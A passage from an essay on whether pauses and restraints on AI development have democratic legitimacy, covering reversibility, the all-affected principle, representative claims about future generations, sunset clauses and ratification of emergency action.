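Governments may also find a restraint harder to lift than they expected. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, and the ban lasted until Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in 2025. Few companies had a supersonic airliner to sell, so few had much reason to campaign against the ban. AI companies would have plenty of reason to campaign against a pause, but patients who might have benefited from a medicine that nobody has invented wouldn't know to join them.

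How easily a pause can be reversed depends on how legislators write it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would stop companies from training advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. A president could then extend the pause without a vote by leaving posts in the department empty. A six-month pause that Congress had to renew would give the public much more control over whether it continued.

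### People who can't vote on it

So far "the public" has meant voters in one country, which many democratic theorists think is too narrow. According to the all-affected principle, people should be able to influence collective decisions that affect them. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that much of the principle's appeal lies in its simplicity. They also describe the frustration of outsiders who have no democratic way to influence state decisions that profoundly affect them.

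Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if an American AI model caused a global catastrophe, about 96 per cent of the people it endangered would have had no vote for Congress. Safety laws raise the same problem, since a patient in Nigeria might die waiting for a medicine that an American pause in AI development had delayed.

Foreigners seem to have a stronger claim to a say in a decision that endangers them than in a law they can avoid. The EU's AI Act binds a Californian company that sells its models in Europe, although its owners can't vote there, but the company can stop selling in Europe. A Kenyan farmer has no similar way to opt out of a worldwide disaster.

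The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it is hard to apply because it includes so many people. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) that who is affected depends on what the group decides, which depends on who may vote. The only way to avoid this circularity is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Because Congress could ban chip exports or start a war, nearly everyone in the world would get a vote on nearly everything.

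*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which is what people wanted it for. If people get votes because they have interests at stake, it also isn't obvious why those votes should be equal, since some people have far more at stake than others.

Those who already have votes are also unlikely to share them. Goodin recalls in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that many middle-class Britons lost interest in reform once they had gained the vote in 1832. Goodin has suggested that states could compensate the outsiders they harm, as a substitute for a worldwide electorate. That might work for a data breach, but nobody could pay compensation after human extinction. A treaty or a global assembly would give foreigners some influence beforehand, though much less than a vote.

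Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that present decisions can affect people several generations from now, so leaving them out of those decisions doesn't violate the principle. An argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit supports this kind of view. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it will have led to different people being born. Another policy wouldn't have made their lives better, because they wouldn't have existed under it. Even if this is right, it only shows that future people have no claim to vote. Most people would still think it wrong to leave them a ruined world. The argument also doesn't apply to today's children, who can't vote and will live longest with the results.

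### Speaking for those who can't answer

Researchers who warn about AI sometimes say that they speak for humanity or for future generations. Michael Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, offers a way to examine this. He treats representation as a claim that someone makes and others may reject, not as a fact that only an election can create. Such a claim has five parts. Suppose a safety institute tells a Senate committee that its director speaks for future generations, who would want a pause:

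- The maker of the claim is the institute.
- The subject, who is supposed to do the representing, is the director.
- The object is the institute's picture of future generations as cautious people.
- The referent is the people who will actually live.
- The audience is the committee.

A description of future generations may not match the people themselves. An optimist could just as easily describe them as angry that their ancestors delayed a cure for cancer. Saward argues that people can normally challenge a claim about them by asking, "who are you to tell me what I want?" A Kenyan can put that question to an American institute, but people born in 2200 can't, so the institute and the optimist can both keep describing them however they like.

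Saward says in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent people can gain some democratic legitimacy if an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Foreigners could accept an institute's claim to represent them by joining the institute or endorsing its proposals through their own organisations. Until they do, the claim may reduce their influence, because senators may feel that they have already heard from Africans.

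The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein argued in a 2014 article that it is "beside the point that no one elected Oxfam". She thought critics of large charities should ask whether those charities misuse their power, not whether they represent people well. This approach suits AI experts better than claiming to represent humanity. A researcher can tell a committee how a law would affect Kenyans or people not yet born, and let its members judge her evidence, without claiming to speak on anyone's behalf.

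A legislature can create a post for someone to speak for future people, as Wales did in 2015 with its Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner reviews public bodies' decisions and makes recommendations but can't veto anything. She may be as wrong as any other advocate about what future people will want, but voters can hold the ministers who appoint her to account.

### Acting quickly with permission

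Lawyers and political theorists have long looked for ways to let governments move fast without giving up democratic control. Two American bills approach this differently. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* a year before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill.

| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar |
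|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Who can change it | Congress, on the energy secretary's proposal | The new AI secretary, every year |
| Main restriction | No release unless the developer takes part in federal testing | No training until the new department is ready; superintelligence banned |
| End date | Seven years, unless Congress renews it | None for the ban |

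The Hawley and Blumenthal bill has a sunset clause, so people who want the testing programme to continue will have to win another vote and defend seven years of results. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by one member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance staff, called the bill "an exciting step", so even someone very worried about extinction can accept a law that expires. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that undoing the superintelligence ban, by contrast, would take new legislation.

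Sunset clauses don't always work as intended. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Seven years is also a long time in AI. Seven years before the 2026 debate over these bills, OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a page. In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter sunset clause for emergency powers. A simple majority of the legislature could extend them for two or three months, but later extensions would need 60 per cent, then 70, then 80. A small minority could then end an emergency, which is a good safeguard against abuse but a serious problem if the danger is real and lasting.

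Officials can act before a vote if their actions are ratified later. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, Congress wasn't in session. President Lincoln enlarged the army without its authority, then asked it to approve what he had done, and it did so that August. The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in 2003 that officials may break the law in an extreme emergency only if they openly admit it and let the public decide afterwards whether to excuse or punish them. The researcher's midnight clause does not meet these conditions because she kept it secret.

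An ordinary law can also let ministers act first and require parliament to ratify the decision later. Ministers imposed England's first COVID-19 lockdown on 26 March 2020 without a vote, under a law that made the rules lapse unless Parliament approved them within 28 sitting days. An AI law could similarly let a minister halt the release of a model at once and require a vote within a month. But the House of Commons didn't vote on the lockdown until 4 May. By then people had obeyed the rules for more than five weeks, and the House could only accept or reject them. Ratification is worth even less when the act can't be reversed, so it suits halting a release much better than allowing one.

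Companies can take reversible measures without waiting for the public to agree. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026. These decisions needed little public authority, because each company was mainly restraining itself and could start again. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published that November, went further and proposed industry-wide limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which developers could raise as safety improved. Rivals could reasonably ask who gave OpenAI the right to suggest where those limits should start, and a government would have to approve them before they could fairly bind anyone else.

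Publishing the evidence helps the public judge whether there is an emergency. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That is useful, but OpenAI chose the measure, and a model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the government would do the testing, but the tests would be classified. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the results, and update it every year.

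Some secrecy is sensible, since a full report on how a model helped design a weapon might help somebody build one. But voters can't judge a danger that only officials and companies have seen. The secretary could publish how many models failed, what kind of harm each might have caused and whether any testers disagreed, without revealing how to build a weapon.
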